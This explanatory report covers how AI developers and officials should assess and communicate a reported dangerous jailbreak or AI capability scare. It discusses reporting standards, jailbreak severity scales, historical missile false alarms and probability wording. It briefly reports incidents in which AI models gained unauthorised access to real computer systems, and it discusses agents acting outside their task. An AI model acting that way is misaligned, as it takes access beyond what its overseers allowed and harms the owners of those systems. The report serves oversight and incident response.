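"The model succeeded on 12 of 20 targets" is nearly useless to someone who does not know which model, which targets or what counts as success. McCaslin and colleagues found that developers' published reports often lack such details, and drew up a reporting standard, STREAM, in consultation with 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups, covering the threat a test addresses, how the testers built and graded it, how they prompted the model, how the model performed, what they compared its performance with, and how they interpreted the results. STREAM applies to chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, but the team expects it would be fairly simple to extend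 to cybersecurity.

Most of the criteria concern facts that a team already has at 14:50: the exact model version, the safeguards in force, the number of test items and runs, the range of uncertainty and the baseline. A developer can easily forget to say whether the safeguards were on, which changes what the result means. A test with safeguards on shows what an ordinary user would get, and one with them off approximates what a user could get after a complete jailbreak. A developer that reports only the test with safeguards on may make its model look safer than it is.

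The most valuable criterion for an emergency is that testers say in advance what result would change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues give an imaginary test of laboratory troubleshooting on which human novices score 60%. If a model scores below 60%, that is strong evidence that it lacks expert ability, because the test is easy. A higher score calls for further tests but is only weak evidence of danger, because answering multiple-choice questions is easier than working at a bench.

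In the cyber example, the team could write down at 14:10 that it will treat the report as a serious capability gain if the jailbroken model beats the rival by eight or more targets out of 20, or breaks any target in the harder class. With samples of this size, chance becomes an unlikely explanation for a gap of about eight. The actual gap was one target, well below that threshold. Without a rule set in advance, the developer could call 12 against 11 a tie and a critic could call it a lead, and both readings would be defensible. A gap below eight would not prove that the models are equal, so the rule is better at detecting a large gain than at ruling out a small one.

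STREAM grades only how well a test is reported, so a developer can meet every criterion while describing a bad experiment. It was also designed for reports that accompany a model's release, which a company has longer than an hour to write. Some details are too dangerous to publish, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give these to an independent body, such as an AI security institute, which can then vouch for them in public.

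### Cyber, biological and agent scares

The sequence of checks suits cyber scares best, because software is easy to copy and an exploit either works or does not. A team can attack 20 copies of a program at once without harming anyone. But some cyber claims take longer to check, because a team cannot reproduce a days-long intrusion in 40 minutes or readily copy a power station.

A biological scare is much harder to settle. Within an hour, a team can check whether the model refuses, whether a jailbreak changes that, whether rival models give similar answers and whether anyone else has asked, but not whether the instructions would work or whether a novice could follow them. Nobody should test the instructions by trying to make a dangerous pathogen. Expert grading alone takes two full days in one of the sample reports that McCaslin and colleagues wrote to illustrate their standard. A human uplift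 study, which compares how well people perform a task with and without the model, takes longer still because researchers have to recruit participants and often randomly assign them to groups.

Benchmarks used to offer a quick way to rule out danger, but they can rarely do so for strong models. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) recounts a 2025 benchmark study in which frontier models outperformed 94% of expert virologists. A model at that level will not score below a novice, so the hypothetical 60% threshold can no longer clear it. But the high score does not show that the model could help someone build a weapon, because, as Hersman cautions, such a test measures knowledge and not the ability to make one.

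Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, expects officials to face a period of high anxiety and little shared information as models approach the most dangerous biological thresholds. Defenders know what cyberattacks look like because they happen often, but biological cases are rare and much of the relevant intelligence is classified. In a biological scare, the developer may have to offer a broad temporary block while slower work continues. Anthropic says it had a very broad biology classifier ready when it launched Fable 5, then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules with outside experts to let more harmless questions through.

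When an AI agent has done something outside its task, the developer urgently needs to find out what it did and whether it is still doing it. A developer with good records can stop the agent, cancel its passwords and list the systems it touched within an hour, although the owners of those systems may hold much of the evidence. If the team asks the agent for an explanation, the answer is just more model output, which they would have to check against the records.

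Repeating the behaviour is much less useful here than with a jailbreak. An agent's conduct depends on a long chain of events that is hard to recreate, and running the agent on real systems again would be reckless. If an agent misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, 20 reruns have only a 2% chance of showing the problem. Finding out why the agent misbehaved may take weeks. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. About a month later, the company was still analysing them and planning an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

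### The missile alerts of 1979 and 1980

American military officers have had to separate real hazards from false alarms in far less than an hour. On November 9, 1979, computers at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a mass Soviet launch. Test data had got into the live system, as GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) explains. Ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Staff at the warning centre contacted the radar sites, which were not detecting an attack (Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*).

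A different fault caused the alert of June 3, 1980. A display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, showed two incoming missiles and soon after, 200. In less than two minutes, the command had ordered its crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, reports that the Pentagon's display later showed 220 missiles as having already landed. The bombers stayed on the ground, and their alert ended 33 minutes after the first false reading.

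Officers at the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), gives three reasons: the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different data. The cause was a faulty chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other posts, which was putting 2s where there should have been zeros.

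The sensors were persuasive because they were independent of the faulty equipment and of each other. Satellites could detect the heat of rocket motors, while radars could track the missiles. Some of the sensor data went to the command posts without passing through NORAD, so officers there could compare the raw readings with NORAD's version.

In an AI scare, capability tests and usage logs come closest to independent checks, because they measure different things and can fail for different reasons. Two teams that replay the same prompts don't protect as well against error, because both may test the wrong model version, or confirm that the safeguard bypass works without checking what it lets someone do that they couldn't do otherwise.

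The analogy with missile warning is limited because a missile in flight always gives off heat and reflects radar. If working sensors detected nothing, that was strong evidence that no attack was under way. A dangerous AI capability can leave no trace until somebody uses it, so clean logs don't rule out a serious hazard. AI developers therefore have to rely more on capability tests, whose small samples make the results uncertain. Independent sensors can also be wrong. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes four false alarms in American, Soviet and Russian warning systems. Three were resolved when space-based sensors showed no massive attack. In the fourth, the satellites caused the alarm because they registered reflected sunlight as missile flames.

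Reproducing a fault on a live system can set off another false alarm. To find the fault in its system, NORAD ran it on June 6 in the same configuration as three days earlier. The error came back, the false missiles reappeared on the displays at Strategic Air Command, and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD later built a separate test facility. An AI developer should reproduce a dangerous behaviour on isolated machines and label its own test accounts, or someone searching the logs may mistake its engineers' experiments for new misuse.

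The officers could also reject an alarm without knowing what had caused it. After the 1979 alert, NORAD's commander told the Air Force that investigators had run tests for four months and still could not reproduce the precise failure (Hartinger, 1980). A developer may similarly be able to show by 14:50 that a jailbreak adds little to what rivals offer, long before it understands why its safeguard failed. It should report that finding without waiting for the explanation.

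Calm relations with Moscow in November 1979 also helped officers doubt the warning from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues, in work summarised by the National Security Archive, that the same errors could have been much more dangerous during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. Officials in June 2026 were more inclined to believe a warning, since many already distrusted Anthropic. Such expectations affect how people read ambiguous evidence, which is a good reason to write down which results would be decisive before the tests begin.

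Warning officers also had a lot of practice. Hart and Goldwater report that from January 1979 to June 1980 the officers held 3,703 routine conferences about unusual readings and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four led to the next level of alert, and none to the highest, which would have brought in the president. Such experience makes people quick to recognise a false alarm, but it can also make them careless. Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead people to ignore a real one.

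## How should severity be graded so that both sides mean the same thing?

After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and that developers had none for deciding which findings were most urgent. In July 2026 it published an early draft of such a standard, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners.

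### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" means five, a CJS-4 jailbreak is 125 times as serious as a CJS-1, and two people whose ratings differ by one level disagree about severity by a factor of five.

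To reach a level, a grader scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score is 4, for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
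- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to produce a working attack, once they know the technique. A jailbreak that works on the first or second try scores high, and one that takes skilled prompting and many retries scores low.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, can score 0.

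Capability gain is graded by how much hacking skill a jailbreak adds, and ease of weaponization by how little skill at prompting AI models it requires. A jailbreak would score high for gain and low for ease if only a prompting expert could use it but it produced an exploit that few hackers could write.

The grader adds up the four scores, and the total determines an initial level. The danger of a jailbreak depends on how much it helps each attacker multiplied by how many attackers can use it. Adding scores can reflect this because Anthropic describes the scale as logarithmic in spirit. If each extra point stands for a several-fold increase in risk, adding points has the effect of multiplying risks.

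The grader adds the scores unless the capability gain is 0. In that case the grader stops there and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or public the technique is. Even if a million people use a jailbreak, they gain nothing if they could already do what it lets them do. The rule makes sense if the axes multiply, since anything multiplied by zero is zero.

Because of the stopping rule, however, small differences in judgement about capability gain matter far more near zero than anywhere else on the scale. Suppose for illustration that every axis runs from 0 to 4. A public jailbreak that works on everything at the first try, but adds only slightly to existing tools, scores 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13 out of 16. If the grader scores the gain as 0 instead of 1, the finding drops to CJS-0.

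Graders may raise the initial level but not lower it. Anthropic's examples of reasons to raise it include a jailbreak that will take a long time to fix and one that becomes much worse when combined with other unresolved findings. The one-way rule is sensible when the grader works for the developer, which usually benefits from a low grade. But the rule applies only to the total, so a developer can still get a low grade by scoring the capability gain at 0. Officials should check that score first. They should also ask whether a grader can raise a finding whose scoring stopped at 0, because the draft is unclear on this.

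Anthropic's Log4Shell example illustrates the stopping rule. If a jailbreak had led a model to the flaw in December 2021, the capability gain would have been above 0, so the grader would have then scored the other axes. For the same jailbreak today, the gain is 0, so the finding is graded CJS-0.

The 2021 case also shows why graders need to be able to raise a level. A technique that found Log4Shell and nothing else would score 0 for breadth, lowering its total, even though the flaw was in a logging tool that a vast number of programs used. Anthropic lists a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as grounds for a higher level, even if the technique that found it is narrow or unreliable.

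A severity grade needs a date because the baseline changes. Discoverability can change even faster than capability gain, because a confidential technique no longer scores low on discoverability once somebody posts it online.

### Grading the 14:00 report

In the invented example, an outside firm reports at 14:00 that a jailbroken model writes working exploits. By 14:50, the developer's tests support the following scores.

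| Axis | Evidence at 14:50 | Score it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbroken model broke 12 of 20 targets and a public rival broke 11; the jailbroken model broke none of 20 harder targets | 0 or low |
| Breadth | The technique worked on several targets but failed on the harder class | Above 0, but probably not the full score |
| Ease of weaponization | The firm's prompts produced exploits that ran | Probably high, unless the prompts needed many retries |
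| Discoverability | The firm reported privately, but three accounts show the same pattern | Low if the accounts belong to the firm or the developer's testers, otherwise higher |

The level depends mostly on whether the capability gain is 0 or 1. If it is 0, the finding is CJS-0 regardless of the other three rows. If it is 1, those rows all count, and at least one of them is probably high.

The totals of 12 and 11 cannot settle this, because the jailbroken model broke at least one target that the rival didn't. The team should use its last few minutes to run the rival again on every such target. If the rival succeeds after a few more tries, a score of 0 is reasonable. The jailbroken model should get as many extra tries on the targets it missed, or the team will understate the gain.

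If retests are still running when the developer calls officials, the developer should give both possible scores and say which targets are in doubt. An official who hears only "CJS-0" will reasonably assume that the developer has ruled out any gain.

### The CNAS axes

Four days before Anthropic outlined its criteria, CNAS proposed four axes of its own:

- **Universality** is whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in one domain, or across several domains.
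- **Depth** is whether it works for a single reply, a longer conversation, or a long task that the model carries out as an agent.
- **Unlocks** is how dangerous the released content is, from minor or already available to severe and otherwise out of reach.
- **Diffusion** is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

The unlocks axis corresponds roughly to capability gain on the CJS scale, universality to breadth, and diffusion to discoverability. Depth has no CJS counterpart. When UK AISI extended its Fable 5 jailbreak from single replies to long agent tasks, the finding became much more serious on the depth axis. A CJS grader would pick up the change only indirectly, for example if the extended jailbreak let the model do more of an attacker's work.

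The two systems would grade some findings differently. For example, a prompt posted online might remove a model's refusals on hacking, chemistry and several other subjects, and keep working throughout long agent tasks, but unlock only what other public models already provide. It would be at or near the top of three CNAS axes and at the bottom of the fourth. CNAS gives no formula for combining the axes, so an official could easily call the finding serious, even though its cyber part would be rated CJS-0.

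The CJS answer is better for an official deciding whether to withdraw the model that afternoon, because withdrawal would prevent little harm. But a grade of 0 could lead a developer to put off the repair. The same prompt may work on the developer's next model, which might be able to do things no rival can. The CNAS axes would still show the weakness.

A bigger difference is who does the grading. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to run a standing process for collecting reports of new jailbreaks, reproducing each attack and its variants, testing it on models from across the industry and assessing its severity. Through it, the agencies would share the findings within government and authorise public disclosure. They would also meet developers every month to review whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

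CNAS sets no deadlines for these steps, and the full process would be hard to finish in an hour. The process would be useful in a scare mostly because of work done beforehand. If CAISI already had accounts with every major developer and a fixed set of test targets, it could repeat the developer's comparison the same afternoon.

### Scales that tie a level to an action

Anthropic has promised a specific response only for the most severe class of jailbreak. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banking systems. In such a case, it will start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. If officials hear that a finding is CJS-2, a less severe class, they learn how serious it is but not what anyone will do about it.

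Nuclear operators work differently. American power plants sort emergencies into four classes:

1. **Unusual event:** safety may have slipped, but nobody expects a release of radiation that would need a response outside the plant.
2. **Alert:** safety has fallen substantially, or may do so.
3. **Site area emergency:** systems that protect the public have failed, or probably will.
4. **General emergency:** the reactor core is suffering serious damage or is about to, and radioactive material may escape the containment building.

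Under the long-standing rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), operators of large reactors must be able to classify an emergency within 15 minutes of the first indications, and to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency of any class. They must notify the NRC immediately afterwards, and no later than an hour after the declaration. In a general emergency, they must also recommend protective measures, such as evacuation or sheltering indoors.

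The operator itself declares the class, so self-grading can work. It works here because the operator has agreed the thresholds in advance with state and local authorities, and the NRC has approved them. Many of the thresholds are instrument readings, which leave little room for argument at the time.

AI developers have no instrument that measures danger directly, but they could agree with officials in advance on how test results translate into severity scores. A developer and CAISI might decide, for example, that a jailbroken model scores at least 2 for capability gain if it beats the best public rival by eight or more targets out of 20. They could also agree on what each level requires, such as a call to CAISI within the hour at CJS-2 and a temporary restriction at CJS-3. The developer would then have much less to negotiate while officials were waiting.

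US cyber officials have their own scale, the cyber incident severity schema, which the government adopted alongside a 2016 presidential directive. It runs from level 0, for unsubstantiated or inconsequential events, to level 5, for imminent threats to large-scale critical infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives. The important boundary is level 3, for incidents likely to have a demonstrable effect on public safety, national security, the economy or other national interests. Under the directive, these incidents count as significant, and federal agencies form a joint group to coordinate the response.

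The names of the levels are confusingly similar to those of the CJS scale.

| Level | Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale | Cyber incident severity schema |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None or informational | Baseline |
| 1 | Low | Low |
| 2 | Medium | Medium |
| 3 | High | High |
| 4 | Critical | Severe |
| 5 | – | Emergency |

A developer that reports "a level 3, high" could mean a jailbreak that nobody has used, while the official who takes the call thinks a national incident is under way. The official could just as easily hear "CJS-0" and assume that nothing serious has happened. An intruder who uses a CJS-0 jailbreak to shut down a chain of hospitals may cause a level 3 incident, even though other models would have helped just as much. In the 14:00 example, if one of the three accounts turns out to be attacking somebody, the developer should report the jailbreak and the attack separately and name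 the scale each time.

An hour into an AI scare, several answers are usually missing, so graders also have to decide how to treat the gaps. NCCIC's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, an online example of a federal scoring tool for cyber incidents, counts unanswered questions as 0 and warns users that the score will be inaccurate until they have answered everything. Filling the gaps with zeros makes the finding look safer than the evidence warrants, so it is better to mark missing answers as unknown and show how high the total could go.

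### Objections to the draft

The CJS scale covers only cyber jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) support it in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, but want developers to agree on similar scales for other catastrophic risks. The four axes would carry over to biology fairly well, though capability gain would be much harder to score within an hour. They fit badly when an agent misbehaves of its own accord, because there is no technique to discover or weaponize.

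Another complaint is that developers wrote the scale and will apply it to their own models. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. Gleave and Barton-Cooper report that companies listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute how severe they are. They argue that developers, who like to boast that their models withstand outside testing, have an incentive to understate severity. The stopping rule gives some grounds for suspicion, because it turns the argument Anthropic made in June into a formula. According to Anthropic's own test results, other models could do everything in Amazon's report, so the finding would presumably have been graded CJS-0.

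The rule is still right in principle, for the reasons Anthropic gave at the time. Officials also have to rely on the developer's own grade in the first hour, when the developer may be the only party with the evidence. But they can make sure that a dishonest grade has consequences later. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that researchers should be able to appeal to an independent expert. If a developer overrides the expert, its leaders would have to sign off on the override, which would appear in published statistics. An appeal would come too late for the first call, but a developer that expects one has a reason to grade carefully.

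Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* goes further and recommends that an independent standards body own the scale. It favours OWASP, a software security organisation that is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and acknowledges the bias. The concern about ownership is still reasonable, as is the warning that officials could have to translate between scales if each company uses its own.

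Moving baselines are a harder problem. Suppose two developers release models in the same week with the same new hacking ability and equally weak safeguards. Each can point to the other's model and score its own jailbreak at 0, although attackers can do far more than they could a month earlier. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls the choice of baseline an open question that might benefit from common practice.

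One remedy is to agree a dated list of the tools that count toward the baseline and update it on a schedule, perhaps at the monthly meetings that CNAS proposes. The list should specify whether a rival model counts in ordinary use or only once jailbroken. It should also distinguish downloadable models, which nobody can recall, from those that a company could withdraw. Officials could then track how far the baseline had risen, which they can't learn from the grade for a single jailbreak.

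A single number can also hide a disagreement. On the simplified axes from earlier, officials might score a jailbreak 3 for capability gain and 1 on each of the others, while the developer scores it 1 for gain, 1 for breadth and 2 on each of the other two. Both totals are 6, so both sides would report the same level even though they disagree about whether the model gives attackers anything important. Exchanging all four scores along with the level would let them see the disagreement.

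Software security has had similar trouble with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10 and was a model for Anthropic's draft. Federal agencies long used the scores to set repair deadlines. According to Resilient Cyber, CISA has since replaced that approach with a decision framework, because the scores didn't reflect whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system was exposed. The CJS scale has a comparable gap. As the newsletter points out, the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. A developer should therefore tell officials the grade, where the model is running and what it can access.

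### Developments since July 2026

Anthropic appears to have started using the scale's terms in its own safety reports. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on September 1, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". Critical is the top level, so the statement does not rule out a jailbreak at CJS-3, which officials would also want to know about.

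In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style system for grading jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira (2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*). These criteria are close to Anthropic's. The Forum's backing could help prevent each company from using its own scale, because its members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which already have an agreement to share information about jailbreaks. But the Forum is an industry body, so its involvement does not answer the objection that developers are grading themselves.

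*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have federal agencies and national laboratories set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires, much as the Energy Department categorises nuclear hazards. Within six months, they would publish levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. This scale would grade models, not jailbreaks, so it could not replace the CJS scale. But officials who received a report about a model would already know how much harm it could do if its safeguards failed completely, and could spend the first hour finding out how much of the safeguards had failed.

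## How should uncertainty be put to people who must decide at once?

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the planner, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed to the wording. He recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that each had a different figure in mind, from about 20% to 80%.

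The board had agreed on a sentence without agreeing on what it meant. A developer's staff can easily do the same when they settle on "unlikely to be serious" a few minutes before calling officials. Adding a severity grade does not solve the problem, because it shows how bad a finding would be if true but not how likely it is to be true.

### The American, British and NATO scales

Kent proposed a fixed range for each of five expressions. "Probable", for example, would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points. Kent also wanted to reserve "possible", without any adjective, for important matters on which nobody could estimate the odds. Colleagues resisted, and Kent dropped the idea of an agreed vocabulary.

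American intelligence agencies now have a scale that ties seven levels of likelihood to percentages, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015). Britain's equivalent, the probability yardstick, appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). NATO uses a coarser scale, which Mandel and Irwin (2021) reproduce in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*.

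| US (Directive 203) | UK (probability yardstick) | NATO |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0% to about 5% | Highly unlikely: below 10% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | – |
| Unlikely, improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 10–40% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to below 50% | Even chance: 40–60% |
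| Likely, probable: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 60–90% |
| Very likely, highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | – |
| Almost certain, nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to below 100% | Highly likely: above 90% |

A 15% chance is "very unlikely" on the American scale, "highly unlikely" on the British one and "unlikely" on NATO's. The British scale also includes "realistic possibility", which is similar to the phrase that caused Kent's trouble. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski reports a quiz on probability phrases in which answers varied most for "realistic possibility".

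These scales are least useful at low probabilities, where small differences may determine what officials should do about an AI model. In the earlier hypothetical case, officials should close access if the probability of a real hazard is above 2.5%. "Very unlikely" starts at 5% on the American scale, so an official who hears it should close access, although most people would find the phrase reassuring. "Remote" is no better, because it covers both 1%, when officials should leave access open, and 4%, when they should close it.

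Probabilities given in words are also hard to combine. Suppose an attack requires three things to go right, and each is "likely" once the previous one has happened. On the American scale, the chance of all three is between 17% and 51%, which could mean anything from "very unlikely" to a roughly even chance. If each step has a number, the official can multiply them.

### How people read probability words

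The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, defines "very likely" as above 90% and "unlikely" as below 33%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues have spent years testing how people interpret the IPCC's probability words. In one study, participants read eight sentences from an IPCC report and estimated the probability that each was meant to convey. Although they could consult the IPCC's table of definitions as they read, only 27% of the British participants' best estimates and 25% of the Australians' fell within the official ranges, according to *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015). In an international study, the vast majority of participants read "very likely" as about 70%, according to Fordham Now, a university news site.

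One remedy is to redefine the phrases to match how people already use them. The psychologist Thomas Wallsten and colleagues had shown that people can rate how well a number such as 20% fits a phrase such as "very unlikely", from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Building on this work, Ho and colleagues used answers from Americans to draw the line between neighbouring phrases at the number that fitted both equally well, then checked the new ranges against British and Australian answers. The share of estimates that fell within range rose to 40% or more, which is a clear improvement but still leaves about half of readers with the wrong idea.

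Printing the numbers next to the words works better. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested Directive 203's terms on 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. Participants read eight statements from American intelligence reports and gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of what the writers meant. The researchers measured the overlap between each person's range and the official one. For example, if someone reads "very unlikely" as 1–15% and the directive defines it as 5–20%, the ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

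| What participants saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates within the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Words, with a link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Words, with the range on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Words, with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people with a link to the table opened it, and busy officials may well be less patient than survey volunteers. Of the four expressions tested, "unlikely" was the one readers interpreted least in line with its official meaning, and it is probably the one a developer under suspicion would most like to use.

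Mandel and Irwin also tested whether a probability word adds anything to a number. Their 1,202 participants read a forecast about the fate of 1,000 displaced civilians, with the probability given as a word, a range of percentages or both. The range alone worked as well as the range with the word, and either worked better than the word alone. A number is also quick to give, since "about five percent" takes no longer to say than "very unlikely". A writer in The Cipher Brief complains that a seven-point scale rarely suits an urgent phone call or email, which is a good argument against making people memorise seven phrases but not against giving a number.

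Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that probability words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey the probability itself, while numbers do the reverse. In experiments by Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, senders used words strategically to persuade their readers. In one experiment, the senders were academic researchers telling government policymakers the size of effects reported in economics papers. An official who knows that a developer has test results should therefore be wary if the developer describes them only in words.

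### The objection that numbers convey false precision

British analysts avoid putting numbers on their judgements. According to UK government guidance, a figure such as 55% could make a judgement look too precise, since most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data. Decision makers might then trust the figure too much and act on it too readily.

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this fear on 407 national security officials at two American military colleges. The officials read fictional proposals, such as a plan to rescue three aid workers held by ISIS. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the target, and others that there was a 65% chance they were. They then used seven-point scales to rate their support for acting and for waiting for more information.

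Among the 199 officials in one group, numbers reduced average support for the rescue from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11. Among the 208 in the other group, who also considered a drone strike and military aid, the effects on support for action were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. Neither group showed any sign that numbers make officials more willing to act on thin evidence. But Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that more caution is not always better. If an AI agent is already loose in other people's systems, waiting for better information may be the worse choice.

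When the 208 officials judged the chances that various statements about world affairs were true, those who answered in percentages had errors about 14% larger, by a standard measure, than those who chose from seven phrases, mainly because their answers were more extreme. The difference was not statistically significant among the better half of the forecasters. So in a scare, an engineer's overly extreme estimate, such as 5% instead of 15%, may be a greater danger than an official's reaction to the number.

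A developer can reduce the danger by giving a range. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to let authors write "Likely (65%–75%)" when their data justified a narrower range than the word usually covers. In the first hour, the evidence will more often call for a wide range, such as 2% to 15%. An honest range need not imply more precision than a word. On the American scale, "unlikely" covers a range of 25 percentage points, though the listener may not know that.

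The British worry has more force when officials see a judgement next to a measurement, because the judgement can then seem as reliable as the measurement. Another team could check a count such as "12 of 20 exploits worked", but "a 10% chance of serious harm" is somebody's opinion. A developer that gives officials both should say which is which.

### Probability and confidence

A range does not fully convey how good the evidence is. British analysts add a rating of high, moderate or low confidence, based on their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex or changeable the situation is. They also explain briefly where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how they could reduce it.

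Under Directive 203, American analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A hurried listener who hears "we have high confidence that misuse is unlikely" may remember only "high confidence" and conclude that misuse is nearly impossible, though "unlikely" allows for a chance as high as 45%.

What an estimate is based on affects whether officials should wait. Suppose one developer puts the chance of a real hazard at 5% because 10 of the last 200 similar reports turned out to be real, while another picks 5% after ten minutes of discussion. Officials who had to decide immediately would have the same reason to act on either estimate. But the second could change a lot once test results arrive, so waiting an hour may be worthwhile. The first is less likely to change unless the developer learns something specific about this report. Low confidence alone does not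 justify a delay, because the missing evidence may be unobtainable. The developer should say what is missing and when it will arrive.

A confidence label is of little use without a reason. A paper from the National Intelligence University lists the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, one of the best-known failures of American intelligence, among estimates that used confidence language without explaining it.

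Directive 203 also requires analysts to describe their sources, including a source's access, motives and possible bias. In a capability scare, officials need this information about both the outside firm that made the report and the developer, which has the best access to the evidence and a strong interest in what it shows. The developer should therefore say who ran each test and whether anyone outside the company has seen the results.

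### Competing explanations and dissent

Officials are often too sure of themselves. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 probability estimates by 1,894 security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements they considered 90% likely were true only 57% of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

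The officials Friedman surveyed were also too ready to believe whatever statement they were shown. He asked some to estimate the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others the chance that ISIS had killed more. The answers to such a pair should add up to about 100%, but across 280 questions the average was 110%. An official who hears "could this jailbreak bring down a power grid?" may likewise give the idea too much weight because someone has raised it.

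These were quick answers to a survey, and officials would take more care over a real decision. But people must also rely on first impressions in the first hour of a scare. Officials who spent about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence became less certain and more accurate. A developer could put a short note about past overconfidence at the top of the form its staff use to draft a brief.

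Friedman also recommends weighing several explanations together. In 2002, American analysts focused on whether Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. The tubes were for conventional rockets, and some of the evidence available at the time supported that explanation. Directive 203 requires analysts to assess plausible alternatives and to say what new evidence would make each more or less likely.

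A developer's preliminary report should do the same, and rank the alternatives. In the invented 14:00 example, the log search found three accounts whose use matched the reported jailbreak. The team might rank the explanations like this:

1. All three belong to the firm that made the report or to the developer's own testers: 60%.
2. At least one belongs to someone else, but all of the use is legitimate security work: 25%.
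3. At least one belongs to an attacker: 15%.

The explanations are mutually exclusive and their probabilities add up to 100%, so raising one probability means lowering another. The most likely explanation is harmless. A developer that reported only that one would leave out the least likely explanation, which matters most to an official because it needs the fastest action.

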